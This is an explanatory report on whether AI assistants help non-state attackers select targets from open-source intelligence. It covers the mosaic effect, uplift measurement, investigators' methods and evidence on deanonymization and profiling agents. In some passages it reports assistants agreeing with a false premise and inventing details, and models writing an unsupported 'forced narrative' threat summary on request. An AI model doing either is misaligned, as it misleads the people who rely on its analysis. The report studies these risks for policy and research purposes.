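# AI assistants, open-source intelligence and target selection by non-state actors

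## What open-source intelligence, target lists and uplift mean

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the practice of answering questions from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as maps, company records, satellite images, official statistics and social media posts. Governments were doing it long before the internet. During the Second World War, British and American monitoring services listened to foreign radio broadcasts to follow enemy activity, as Karen Emslie recounts in *The AI Spy*, published in Communications of the ACM. Journalists, companies, human rights investigators and hobbyists now do it too. AI assistants, which are general-purpose AI systems that people use through conversation, can take over part of the work because they search, read, translate and summarise quickly.

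An armed group or a lone attacker might use the same help from an assistant to choose whom or what to attack. This raises the questions of whether assistants make such people better at choosing targets and what AI companies can do about it. Much of the argument over both questions goes wrong because people use a few terms loosely.

### From public facts to an answer

ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) in *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* as intelligence that comes only from publicly or commercially available information and addresses a specific priority, requirement or gap. A street map, for example, is open-source information, and it contributes to OSINT once somebody uses it to find something out.

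Open-source information includes more than what is free on the web. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a handbook for war crimes investigators from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, defines it as information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. The definition excludes information obtained by talking to another internet user. Hacked or leaked material that someone has posted publicly technically qualifies, though law and ethics may limit its use.

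The handbook divides an investigation into six phases, from online inquiry to analysis, which investigators repeat as findings raise new questions. One phase, preservation, matters mostly to people who may go to court. For other purposes, five stages are enough: asking a question, then collecting, checking, combining and assessing information.

An invented case shows all five. A reporter on a small-town newspaper wants to know whether a bakery chain is about to open a shop in the town. She finds a planning notice for a large extractor flue in an empty shop on Mill Street, the chain's advertisement for a baker, "north of the county, March start", and an oven seller's photograph of a delivery, with a clock tower in the background. She checks whether the notice is current, whether the photograph is recent and whether the clock tower is the town's. She puts the three together and infers that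 the chain will open a bakery on Mill Street in March. Finally, she assesses how sure she is, given that a pizzeria would also need a flue.

Beginners tend to skimp on the assessment, so they can be too confident in their conclusions. Suppose her conclusion needs all three clues to mean what she thinks they mean, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so she is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Sarah Cammarata, an OSINT trainer whom Emslie interviewed, says more generally that the data are only as powerful as the analysis that comes with them.

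### The mosaic effect

Nobody had published the bakery's plan. Three separate public facts gave it away once somebody laid them side by side. Combining public facts into a picture that none of them gives alone is aggregation, and the mosaic effect is what can result: pieces that are harmless or dull one at a time become significant, sometimes sensitive, together. The US health department's wording, which appears in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Mosaic effect*, speaks of scattered pieces of limited use that gain significance in combination. It adds that even anonymised data may let someone re-identify people if enough similar or complementary datasets are available. (The Centre is a United Nations body that helps aid organisations share data.)

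United States law has long let officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items. *Compilation*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows this if the items together reveal an additional association or relationship that merits classification and that no single item reveals. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Chief of Naval Operations had told the Navy's classifiers to pay more attention to such compilations.

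The effect also occurs in ordinary data. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data environment mapping to assess the mosaic effect* includes work by a researcher who compared public household surveys from one humanitarian setting and found a number of records in different surveys that very likely described the same household. Each survey held details that the other lacked, so the researcher could learn more about a household from the linked records than from either survey alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) warned that outsiders can do the same with the records of aid programmes and harm the people the programmes serve.

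Checking items one by one does not catch the risk that comes from combining them. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Exploring the mosaic effect on HDX datasets* discusses this risk for the Centre's data platform, which held almost 20,000 public datasets at the time. Staff checked every dataset for personal or sensitive content and had a process for judging the disclosure risk of individual datasets, but they still had to consider what someone could learn by linking several. The paper also notes that linking can serve insight as well as harm, which is why nobody proposes banning it outright.

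The mosaic effect is easy to overstate, because most collections of public facts reveal nothing that their separate entries don't. A list of every library in a county is one example. The American rule contains a good test, which is whether the whole shows a relationship that no part shows. When it does, a common dispute about AI becomes easier to understand. One person points out that everything the assistant used was already public, and another that nobody had put it together before. They can both be right, because they disagree about how much putting it together added.

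### Target lists and the people who might make them

A target list is a set of people or places that someone has selected for attack, with the information that supports the selection. This selection distinguishes it from a telephone directory or a tourist guide, which may contain the same names and addresses. Nobody compiled the directory or guide for an attack, and it gives no reason to choose one entry over another as a target.

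This report covers target selection by non-state actors, meaning attackers, cells and armed groups that are not part of a government. They differ enormously in staff, time and skill, and fall roughly into three kinds.

A lone attacker may have months to prepare, but must do all the reading and checking themselves, with only the skills they already have. Lone attackers are not always isolated, however. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from CSIS, a Washington research institute, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian write that the most persistent threat in the United States often comes from radicalised individuals or small cells, many of them well connected online without belonging to any formal organisation.

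A small cell is a few people who can divide the work. One may know a language or a trade that the others do not. But each extra member is another person who must be trusted and who may be caught, and members usually have jobs and families that limit their time.

An organised group that holds territory or has a state behind it can pay people to gather information full-time for years, and it can ask local residents for information. A sponsoring state may also share what its own intelligence service knows. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to give sponsors more ways to offer deniable technical support.

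How much an assistant helps an attacker depends on what the attacker lacks. Saving forty hours of reading helps someone working alone a good deal, but it helps an organisation with a research staff very little. Lone attackers may still not gain the most overall, because a person who attacks a familiar place may need no research.

### Uplift and the baseline

The word for what an assistant adds is uplift: the improvement in what a person achieves with an AI system over what the same person would achieve with the best alternative. As a formula,

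uplift = (chance of success with the assistant) − (chance of success with the best alternative).

The second term, the baseline, is what the person could do with search engines, manuals and help from other people. Two more invented examples, both harmless, show that uplift has little to do with how many questions a system answers.

A retired teacher wants to visit all twelve public libraries in her county in one week. She asks an assistant for the addresses, opening hours and buses. The county council prints the same information on a single page. Her chance of completing the tour is 95 percent with that page and 96 percent with the assistant. The assistant's uplift is therefore one percentage point, even though it answers all her questions correctly.

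Her neighbour wants to know which churches in the region once had bells from a certain foundry. The evidence is in 3,000 scanned pages of parish accounts in Latin, Dutch and German, many of them in old handwriting. He reads only English and has two free weekends. With a search engine and dictionaries, his chance of producing a sound list is perhaps 5 percent. The assistant fails on a fifth of the pages and gets some dates wrong, but it reads the rest, and he can check doubtful entries against the scans. With its help, his chance rises to 65 percent, an uplift of 60 points. This is far more uplift than in her case, even though the assistant's answers were worse. A historian with three trained helpers and a year for the same task might have a 90 percent chance without the assistant, which leaves room for an uplift of ten points at most. Uplift therefore depends on the system, the user and the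 task, so no AI model has a single uplift figure.

Some researchers measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. A rise from 1 to 5 percent is a fivefold gain but only four points, while a rise from 50 to 90 percent is forty points but less than a doubling. When a person's baseline is zero, the ratio goes to infinity, which the paper treats as a sign that the system has made someone newly capable. The paper gives a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect. But because a chance of success cannot exceed 100 percent, the ratio cannot reach five when the baseline is above 20 percent. A fivefold threshold would therefore miss even a very large improvement among people who already do fairly well unaided.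 Measuring the difference instead can make a fivefold rise in a very rare success look negligible.

Uplift can also be measured by speed. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compared how fast people finished computer-security challenges with and without AI. The apparent gain for novices was not statistically significant.

Choosing the baseline is harder than choosing the formula. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running experiments of this kind, and found that studies differ widely in what they let the comparison group use. Some allow only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others provide human experts or different software. Those choices can produce very different uplift figures for the same assistant. The baseline also shifts as AI enters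 everyday tools and freely downloadable models improve. A company deciding whether to release a new model may reasonably ask what it adds to the models people already have. A government that wants to know what AI as a whole has changed needs a comparison without AI, which gets harder to arrange every year. One of the experts worried about a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline rises with the technology, so each new model seems to add little while the total change becomes large.

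### Four claims that people run together

When someone says that an AI assistant "can help terrorists find targets", they may mean any of these:

1. The system answers the question.
2. The answer is correct.
3. The user does better with the system than with the best alternative.
4. More harm follows.

None of them guarantees the next. In a compliance test, researchers send a system harmful requests and count refusals to see whether it answers. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming, in which specialists try to coax forbidden output from a model, stops as soon as the output appears and rarely includes a comparison with ordinary web search. An answer can add little to what such a search would provide. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied requests for help with fraud and judged that most outputs were refusals or offered no more than a basic internet search would. Nor does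 being correct determine how much an assistant helps, since the teacher's made little difference although it was always right, and her neighbour's made a large difference despite often being wrong.

To learn whether users do better with an AI system, researchers need an uplift trial, which compares people who have the system with similar people who do not. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they give students or professionals a narrow task instead. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Knowledge may also be the wrong thing to measure. In biology, a lack of skill often holds untrained people back, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025).

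Showing that a better-informed user will cause more harm is harder still. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a success does. Better target information could affect any of the three, but choosing a target is only one part of an attempt. Suppose that, without AI, people choose targets well 90 percent of the time and manage everything else 20 percent of the time. They succeed in 18 percent of attempts, and a perfect adviser on targets would raise that only to 20 percent. If they chose well just 30 percent of the time, the same adviser would raise their success rate from 6 percent to 20 percent. Byman and Subrahmanian give reasons to expect untrained people to remain poor at the other parts of an attack, which often fails because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry observe that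 it is often unclear whether people worried about malicious use of AI misjudge how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Few people on either side deny that assistants correctly answer many questions about public facts. They disagree about whether a would-be attacker does better with an assistant than without one, and whether more people get hurt as a result. Much of that disagreement depends on how often attackers would choose targets well without AI, and whether that figure is closer to 90 percent or 30 percent.

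## How open-source investigators work and what they use AI for

Journalists and human rights groups do much of the open-source work that the public sees. Two especially useful examples are Bellingcat, a collective of researchers and citizen journalists who investigate with public material, and Airwars, a London group that records harm to civilians in war. Both publish their methods because they need strangers to believe them. Those methods show which tasks take time and skill, and therefore where an AI assistant could help. An attacker choosing a target would face some, but not all, of the same work.

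### Preserving and checking material

Online evidence disappears when platforms remove violent footage that breaks their rules or people delete their own posts. In the Berkeley Protocol, OHCHR therefore advises investigators to save anything likely to vanish, even if they have not finished checking it. They should also attach a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file. They leave the saved copy untouched, work on a duplicate and keep a record, which lawyers call the chain of custody, of everyone who handles the evidence. Bellingcat's *Yemen Methodology & Collection Protocol* assigns preservation to a separate organisation, the Yemeni Archive, so the investigators do not look after their own evidence.

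Investigators check an item's source, file and content. To check the source, they ask who posted the item first, whether that account's other posts fit its story and whether its owner has ties to either side. They can rarely be sure they have found the original, because a video may have circulated in private messages before anyone posted it publicly. The file may contain a date or a location, but platforms often strip these out. The content may show buildings, plants or signs that fit one place and not another. Geolocation means working out where a picture was taken, and chronolocation means working out when. OHCHR warns that identifying a person from their features usually takes a trained forensic expert.

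A correct location does not prove that footage is genuine. Staff of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, give an example in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions*. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran. Fact-checkers matched the buildings and declared the video real, while experts in detecting AI-made images found signs that someone might have altered it. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened, but it was unclear whether this video showed it.

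Investigators therefore look for a different kind of corroboration. In 2017 Bellingcat located the site of an execution and noted what looked like bloodstains in a satellite image. Gisela Pérez de Acha, an investigative reporter, uses the case in PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) to argue that an open-source finding is a lead that still needs confirmation. Confirming this finding would have required a witness or someone who had tested the stains.

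Airwars follows a set procedure for corroboration and review. A researcher starts from a claim that an attack harmed civilians at a certain place and time, then looks for every public source that mentions it. Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) calls the result a "researched" incident. A second team compares the sources, estimates the casualties, asks who was responsible and, where possible, pinpoints the location. The incident is classed as "assessed" only after at least three rounds of review.

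Airwars' *Civilian harm from explosive weapons use in Gaza* (2023) gives an incident the final grade "confirmed" only if one of the warring parties accepts responsibility, so many incidents that almost certainly happened will never be "confirmed". Two or more credible reports normally make an incident "fair", and a claim without corroboration is "weak". Airwars gives casualties as a range, which starts at zero if sources disagree about whether the dead were civilians.

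The Berkeley Protocol also sets standards for investigators. They should test several explanations rather than collect support for one, record how they searched and admit gaps in the evidence. Because of these gaps, the number of posts is a poor guide to the number of crimes. For example, someone who searches online for reports of rape in a conflict will mostly find attacks on women of reproductive age outside marriage, because people post less about male, elderly or married victims.

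An attacker can skip the chain of custody and the published explanation, since no judge or editor will see the work, but still needs information that is right and up to date.

### The count of damage at American bases

The Washington Post's 2026 count of damage at American military sites in the Middle East is a good example of large-scale image checking. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, Iranian state-affiliated news agencies published satellite images that they said showed successful strikes. The Post's report, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), explains how reporters decided which images to trust.

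Iran had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and American satellite companies were withholding recent images of the region at their government's request, so the reporters compared three imperfect sources. The Iranian images were sharp and recent but came from one side in the war. Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme, offered recent, independent images with much less detail. Planet, an American company, had sharp, independent images, but generally none from after 8 March. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how the reporters laid the images over one another. They could see a building before a strike in a Planet image, see its apparent destruction in the Iranian image, and use the Copernicus image to check whether anything at that spot had changed.

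The reporters first checked that 128 Iranian images showed the places named in their captions. They left out 19 because the comparison with Copernicus images was inconclusive. They judged the other 109 authentic and found no sign of manipulation in any. In a separate search of Planet's images, they found 10 damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian images did not show. In total, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites. Two outside analysts checked the work.

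The true number is probably higher. When the reporters had no sharp image to compare with the Iranian one, they counted a single structure even if several appeared to have been hit. They also left out sites that American forces did not operate, and they had no images from after 14 April. According to Columbia Journalism Review, newer Planet images would have let them analyse the damage more precisely and with full confidence in the Iranian pictures.

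This kind of comparison could not answer some questions, such as whether troops had already left a building when it was hit. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images for the Post, said that American forces might have let some missiles through to save interceptors, or made empty places look occupied. He also called the attacks precise because the images showed no stray craters, but Iran chose which images to publish, which weakens that inference. A military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive but gave no specifics.

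The images also do not show how Iran chose its targets. The Post had reported separately that Russia gave Iran intelligence, and Iran has its own satellite images, so the case reveals little about what a small group could do with public material. Four reporters produced the count, which gives an idea of the labour involved, and they do not mention AI in their published method.

### Publishing without causing harm

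Public material can hurt people when an investigator draws attention to it. Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* forbids researchers to publish private details without a full public-interest justification, or to expose a subject's relatives unnecessarily. They may use a screenshot of a post instead of a link, to blur faces and remove names. Airwars lets bereaved families ask it to take down a photograph. It shares unfinished records only with users it trusts, and withdraws access from anyone who makes them public.

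For Pérez de Acha, whether to publish a detail depends on its purpose. Naming a commander responsible for an atrocity is accountability journalism, but publishing a private person's home address or daily routine is not. Many cases fall in between. If Bellingcat publishes exactly where a video was filmed, others can check its work, but they may also be able to find the person who filmed it. Under Bellingcat's rules, staff should be open about their methods and protect vulnerable people, and they must decide for themselves what to do when the two conflict.

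OHCHR and Pérez de Acha also disagree about how much to collect. OHCHR advises investigators to gather personal information only when they need it for a stated purpose, and only in proportion to that purpose. Pérez de Acha replies that this suits prosecutors better than reporters, who should ask whether a public post is relevant to the story. She has a point about deadlines and about formal systems that a newsroom would never use. But the mosaic effect is a reason to prefer the stricter rule, since a thief could exploit a reporter's folder of public posts even if the reporter published none of them.

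Investigators disagree more sharply about delay. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation who also checked the Post's count, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week wait before releasing satellite images "solves the targeting problem" and that an indefinite one is hard to justify. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, answered that images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while governments are still arguing about what happened. He cited a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed responsibility, and early satellite images helped several news outlets show that the United States had probably carried it out. A two-week wait would have left the official account unchallenged for longer. Both risks are real, and no single waiting period can remove both. Delay protects buildings much less than it protects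 people and things that move.

### The work investigators give to AI

Finding and sifting material takes investigators the most time, so it was the first task they used AI for. Airwars calls its own searching "painstaking", and journalists who must read thousands of posts may spend months on them.

Many of the published successes use an older kind of AI, which learns to recognise one thing from examples that people have labelled. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum (2025), in *AI for Open Source Investigation*, describe how The New York Times trained a system to find bomb craters in images of Gaza, and how the Los Angeles Times trained another to spot misclassified crimes. These systems work well when there are many examples and the category is clear, but they do badly with, for instance, a new weapon, because few pictures of it exist. Their main advantage is that the same input can produce the same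 output, so another investigator can repeat the test.

Large language models, the technology behind AI assistants, need no such training for each task. The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes an ambitious use of them. BBC Eye, an investigative documentary team, built a system of several agents to study Russian nationalist groups that carry out raids on migrants. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. These agents collected 10,000 posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments of them, such as whether a post mentioned a raid. The team estimated that the work would have taken people weeks or months. The system also picked up euphemisms for migrant workers, which reporters who spoke no Russian then checked with colleagues who did.

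The journalists kept control of each step. They had considered letting the agents collect, assess and analyse everything from one instruction, but found that the system guessed less and strayed from the task less when a reporter decided what came next. Team members then checked the evidence behind hundreds of leads by hand. Such checks catch posts that the system wrongly flagged, but not relevant posts that it missed. Missed posts are a bigger problem for a reporter who wants a total than for one who wants a few good leads. BBC Eye's account gives no rate for either kind of error.

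Investigators also use AI for more modest tasks. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives the examples of pulling names and tables out of scanned records, building timelines from court papers and finding identity documents in large leaks. It recommends giving AI narrow tasks and checking its output systematically. In *Trust but Verify* by Robinson, Heisler and Stummvoll (2025), practitioners also describe using assistants to summarise hundreds of sources and decide which to read first. Adoption is uneven, which CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, attributes to poor data, lack of expertise or money, and the need to keep sources confidential.

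Investigators disagree about how much to use generative AI, which produces new text or images. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum would limit it mainly to experiments and to helping build more conventional tools. They object that it may answer the same question differently each time, so nobody can retrace the investigation. Bellingcat doesn't allow it to be used to write articles or make pictures for publication, but lets researchers use it to help with a geolocation or find patterns in data, provided that a member of staff verifies everything and readers know AI was used. Bellingcat's rule seems better for finding leads, because if a person can confirm a lead from the original material, it hardly matters whether the AI system would find it again.

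In many projects, verification takes fewer hours than sifting, but it requires more judgment and local knowledge. Airwars found that people in Gaza rarely name the Israeli state when they report a strike. Its Arabic-speaking researchers recognise the phrases that local people use instead. An outsider might not understand what those phrases imply, even with a good translation.

### Invented facts and forced narratives

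The errors that investigators report are often plausible, which makes them hard to notice. Jess Ben Arosh, an analyst in Toronto whom Robinson and colleagues interviewed, used an AI research tool to investigate herself. Every fact it collected was correct, but it concluded that her analytical work and her earlier acting career belonged to two different women in the city.

The wording of a question can also cause an error. WITNESS staff showed Google's Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv, and it identified the scene correctly when they asked a neutral question. But when they said they had read that the picture came from the Los Angeles fires, it agreed and invented background details. These were single examples from about a year ago, and some later tests gave better answers. Still, the examples show that an assistant may confirm a theory the user already favours, even when it is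 wrong.

Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*. They invented an organisation, the CtrlZ Society, and gave eight models posts, a news article and other records they had written about it. All eight found no evidence when asked whether foreign intelligence services were involved. But many suggested that the group might be in Iceland, only because the company that registered its web address was based there.

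The researchers then asked for a short intelligence summary stating that the group was a credible and imminent threat, which nothing in the records supported. They call the result a forced narrative. According to the paper's text, most models refused, but its results table lists a forced narrative for five of the eight. The models included Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are now old. The researchers also told the models to write something false instead of asking them what the evidence showed, but someone who read only the finished summary couldn't know that.

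Anecdotes and small tests cannot show how often such errors occur. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) surveys 74 studies. More than 20 named invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often they occurred in an OSINT system's output. It found a rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that nobody else can reproduce.

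If each statement in a report had a 4 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a report with 25 statements would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. An investigator who did not know which statements were unsupported would have to check them all, and would lose some of the time the system had saved.

Overall, the survey concludes that researchers have demonstrated AI tools faster than they have evaluated them. They have studied collection and analysis at length, but paid much less attention to verification and reporting. They have also tested agents only on honest material, although public sources contain many falsehoods. One study in the survey found misinformation in 9 percent of almost two million tweets from OSINT communities. Results also depend on the test. On multiple-choice questions about computer security, GPT-4o, an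 older OpenAI model, scored 91 percent, while human experts averaged 72 percent. But when other researchers had models sort articles, search further and draft reports as analysts do, none was good enough at the harder parts.

Palmieri and colleagues chose their studies by hand, and 14 of the 74 were about unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing. Most of the papers date from 2023 to 2025, so the survey is better evidence of how rarely researchers measured reliability than of how reliable today's systems are. For now, Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI help collect and sort material while people remain responsible for verification and reporting, much as BBC Eye and Bellingcat already do.

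## The case that AI assistants add a great deal

AI shortens the work of searching and sorting public material, which can take a newsroom months. Some researchers and officials expect armed groups and lone attackers to benefit in the same way. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that terrorist groups "have long recognized what these systems can do for them". People who hold this view need to show only that an assistant makes skilled work much quicker and easier, even if it discovers nothing a skilled investigator could not.

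### Practical obscurity

A fact has practical obscurity when people are allowed to find it but doing so takes more work than they are willing to do. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that large language models have ended this protection for people who post under pseudonyms. Their AI agents identified many of the people behind test profiles, which were easier to identify than most real ones, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. According to Lermen and colleagues, the models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, so they do not necessarily surpass human ability, but they do in minutes what could take a person hours.

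Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator charges $50 an hour and needs four hours to identify one person, while an AI agent charges $4 per person. Identifying a hundred people then costs $20,000 with the investigator and $400 with the agent. At the investigator's price, obscurity protects anyone whom an enemy would pay less than $200 to identify. The agent's lower price removes that protection from people whom an enemy would pay between $4 and $200 to identify. If the labour-cost argument is right, AI should make target lists longer and add little-known people and places to them. It should matter much less to someone choosing a famous building.

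Lermen and colleagues do not discuss armed attacks. Their nearest example is a hostile group that identifies important employees and decision makers, befriends them online and later exploits the relationship. Extending their argument to violence requires assuming that attackers wanted public information but went without it because collecting it took too long. Easier collection changes little for attackers who already had the information or who chose targets that needed no research.

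### Minutes instead of weeks

Kappler (2025), in *OSINT*, makes the boldest claim about time, writing that extremist groups now produce targeting dossiers "within minutes rather than weeks". Kappler attributes this speed to commercial satellites, leaked data, face recognition and encrypted messaging. None of these is an AI assistant, and only face recognition is AI.

Kappler gives no timings for collecting public material before or after AI assistants became available. The two main examples are an arson attack in London, whose organiser sent the attackers satellite images five days beforehand, and Hamas's files on Israeli personnel. Kappler mentions no AI assistant in either case, and says the Hamas files took years to compile. The examples show that attackers use public material, but not that they now collect it faster.

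In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to compile profiles of people from public sources. They built an agent to do this and compared it with human experts on 30 computer science researchers who had agreed to take part. The experts took 18 minutes per person on average and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent, tested with three leading models, took between 5 and 21 minutes and found between 70 and 101 facts, of which 79 to 93 percent were correct. Chen and colleagues put the cost at under $3 a person.

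The agent found far more facts per minute than the experts did. But the experts took 18 minutes per person rather than weeks, and at that pace one expert could cover all 30 people in about nine hours. With one of the models, the agent was slower than the experts. The extra facts matter only if they would change somebody's decision, which the experiment did not examine. Some were also false, since 93 percent accuracy on 96 facts leaves about seven errors per person. The participants were also unusually easy to research, because Chen and colleagues chose researchers for their rich and reliable public records.

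This is good evidence that AI makes it easier to gather many facts about well-documented people. It doesn't show how long an attacker would have needed without AI, which depends on how much the attacker wants to know.

### Groups without analysts

If easier research matters most to attackers who have no researchers, the weakest attackers should gain the most from an assistant. Fishman (2026) makes this argument about ability in general in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*. Fishman once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and has since co-founded a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, a commercial interest that the essay discloses. AI has turned mediocre programmers into good ones and let people who are not programmers build software. Fishman expects something similar in political violence: "Raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling."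 However, the essay is about drones and autonomous weapons, so applying its argument to target lists is an extrapolation.

Juelich's fieldwork, 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, gives some support. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions used AI for purposes including tactical planning and reviewing missions afterwards. One former fighter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But trial and error is more a way of learning to handle weapons than of choosing targets, and Boko Haram is a large organisation that can send people to look at a place. The interviews show that fighters want this kind of help, but not that the weakest attackers gain the most from it.

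AI assistants may help more with target research than with weapons. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* draws on earlier studies that separate explicit knowledge, which a manual can contain, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. An assistant can supply explicit knowledge much more easily than tacit knowledge, and target research is mostly reading. But professional investigators find that checking and judging material takes experience too. The argument therefore holds only if the lack of an analyst was what held weak groups back, and if a beginner with an assistant can do what the analyst would have done, including noticing when an answer is wrong.

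### Mistakes that a group can afford

Fishman also gives a reason why a beginner might not need to notice. Autonomous weapons may pick the wrong target, they are expensive to waste, and destroying the wrong thing has political and moral consequences. Fishman expects all three problems to restrain states more than terrorists, who often use cheap weapons and attack unprotected civilians. Broekaert and Clarke quote Fishman's conclusion that a "willingness to accept imprecise targeting" will let such groups make do with less capable open-weight models.

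The same reasoning applies to lists. A pizzeria that sends leaflets to people who have just moved house can tolerate one wrong address in five, while a bailiff must check every address before knocking. If an armed group is more like the pizzeria, it can skip the verification that takes investigators so much skill, and an error rate that a newsroom would find unacceptable hardly matters.

Fishman writes in the same essay that many groups calibrate their violence carefully. These groups lose supporters when they kill the wrong people, so they have reason to check. A group that doesn't mind whom it harms has little use for a target list, with or without AI. The error-tolerance argument works best for groups in between, which care that a victim belongs to some category but not which member of the category it is.

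The kind of error matters as well. An organisation that attacks often can survive a wasted attempt, but a lone attacker usually gets one chance, so an out-of-date answer may ruin the whole plan. The argument assumes that most of the mistakes assistants make would not matter to the attacker.

### Fewer accomplices

Everyone who helps with research also knows about the plot. Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* extends this into a general theory that leaders of armed groups must control their members while staying hidden, and that most ways of controlling people leave traces a government can find. Marone (2014), reviewing the book, explains that leaders therefore trade secrecy against both the efficient use of money and control over which targets their members attack. Shapiro's evidence includes 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups.

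Shapiro (2013), in *Models of Terrorist Organization*, puts the second trade-off into mathematics. A leader and an operative may disagree about the best target. The leader can send an order, but sending it carries a risk, for example that the authorities catch the courier. With a single attack and an operative who obeys, the leader should send the order only if

c < ρ × b,

where c is the security cost of the message, ρ is the chance that the operative would otherwise choose a different target, and b is what the leader gains from an attack on the preferred one. If b is 10 and ρ is 0.3, the message is worth sending at any cost below 3. Shapiro's full model adds a second attack and lets the leader punish disobedience, but the basic comparison is the same.

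Broekaert and Clarke think chatbots could ease this dilemma. The Islamic State has used "virtual planners", operatives who coach supporters over the internet. A supporter who asks a chatbot instead of a planner sends fewer messages to the group and leaves its members more time for other work. One historical precedent supports the argument. Marone points out that the Provisional IRA reorganised itself in the late 1970s and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to new organisational technology and considers such innovations rare, but AI could be another.

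But an ordinary assistant replaces only some of the messages. It can give advice, but it doesn't know which target the leader wants, so a leader who cares about the choice must still send an order. Broekaert and Clarke think it plausible that the Islamic State will build bots that give guidance on its behalf. Such bots would come closer to replacing the leader's messages. Asking a company's chatbot also exposes the plan to the company, so Broekaert and Clarke think much depends on whether supporters find private chatbots they like.

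The argument also assumes that accomplices are a net danger to a plot, and the figures on this conflict. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 failed plots against American targets and found that the authorities usually stopped them through ordinary policing and domestic intelligence collection, which revealed what the plotters were doing. This fits the idea that every extra member is a liability, as does a model that the firm RMS built for insurers. According to the trade publication ProgramBusiness, the model estimates that the authorities are twice as likely to foil a cell of three as a lone attacker, and up to 95 percent likely to foil a cell of ten.

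Records of actual plots, however, suggest that lone attackers succeed less often than those who work with others. *More plot participants, greater rate of attack success*, a summary from the terrorism research consortium START, reports that 50 percent of American plots with one participant succeeded, compared with 60 percent of those with two or three and 73 percent of those with four or more. Another study, covered in Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study*, found that 30 percent of lone attackers completed their plans, compared with 40 percent of pairs and 41 percent of groups. Lone attackers were also more likely to signal their intentions online.

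These rates mix two effects, because an extra member increases the risk of exposure but also adds labour and skill. A defender of the argument can reply that an assistant adds the labour without the exposure, and so gives one person some of the advantages of a group. That is plausible if the extra members mainly did research, but an assistant is a poor substitute if they did physical work or encouraged one another.

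In the START data, plots with two or fewer known preparatory acts succeeded 68 percent of the time, while those with more than ten succeeded 23.5 percent of the time. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) concludes that more sophisticated plots are more likely to attract police attention. An assistant that encouraged a beginner to attempt something elaborate could therefore make failure more likely.

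### Small gains, many attackers

Broekaert and Clarke are cautious about how much AI helps with any one attack. They expect only a moderate increase in the severity of the more likely scenarios, including those that involve planning. But they add that small efficiencies "can compound into large-scale effects over time".

Gains multiply when an assistant helps with several parts of the same attempt. Suppose an attempt has five parts, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is about 8 percent. If an assistant raises each part's chance to 66 percent, the overall chance rises to almost 13 percent, an increase of more than half. If it helps only with choosing the target, the overall chance rises to less than 9 percent. The argument is therefore much weaker for target selection alone than for planning as a whole.

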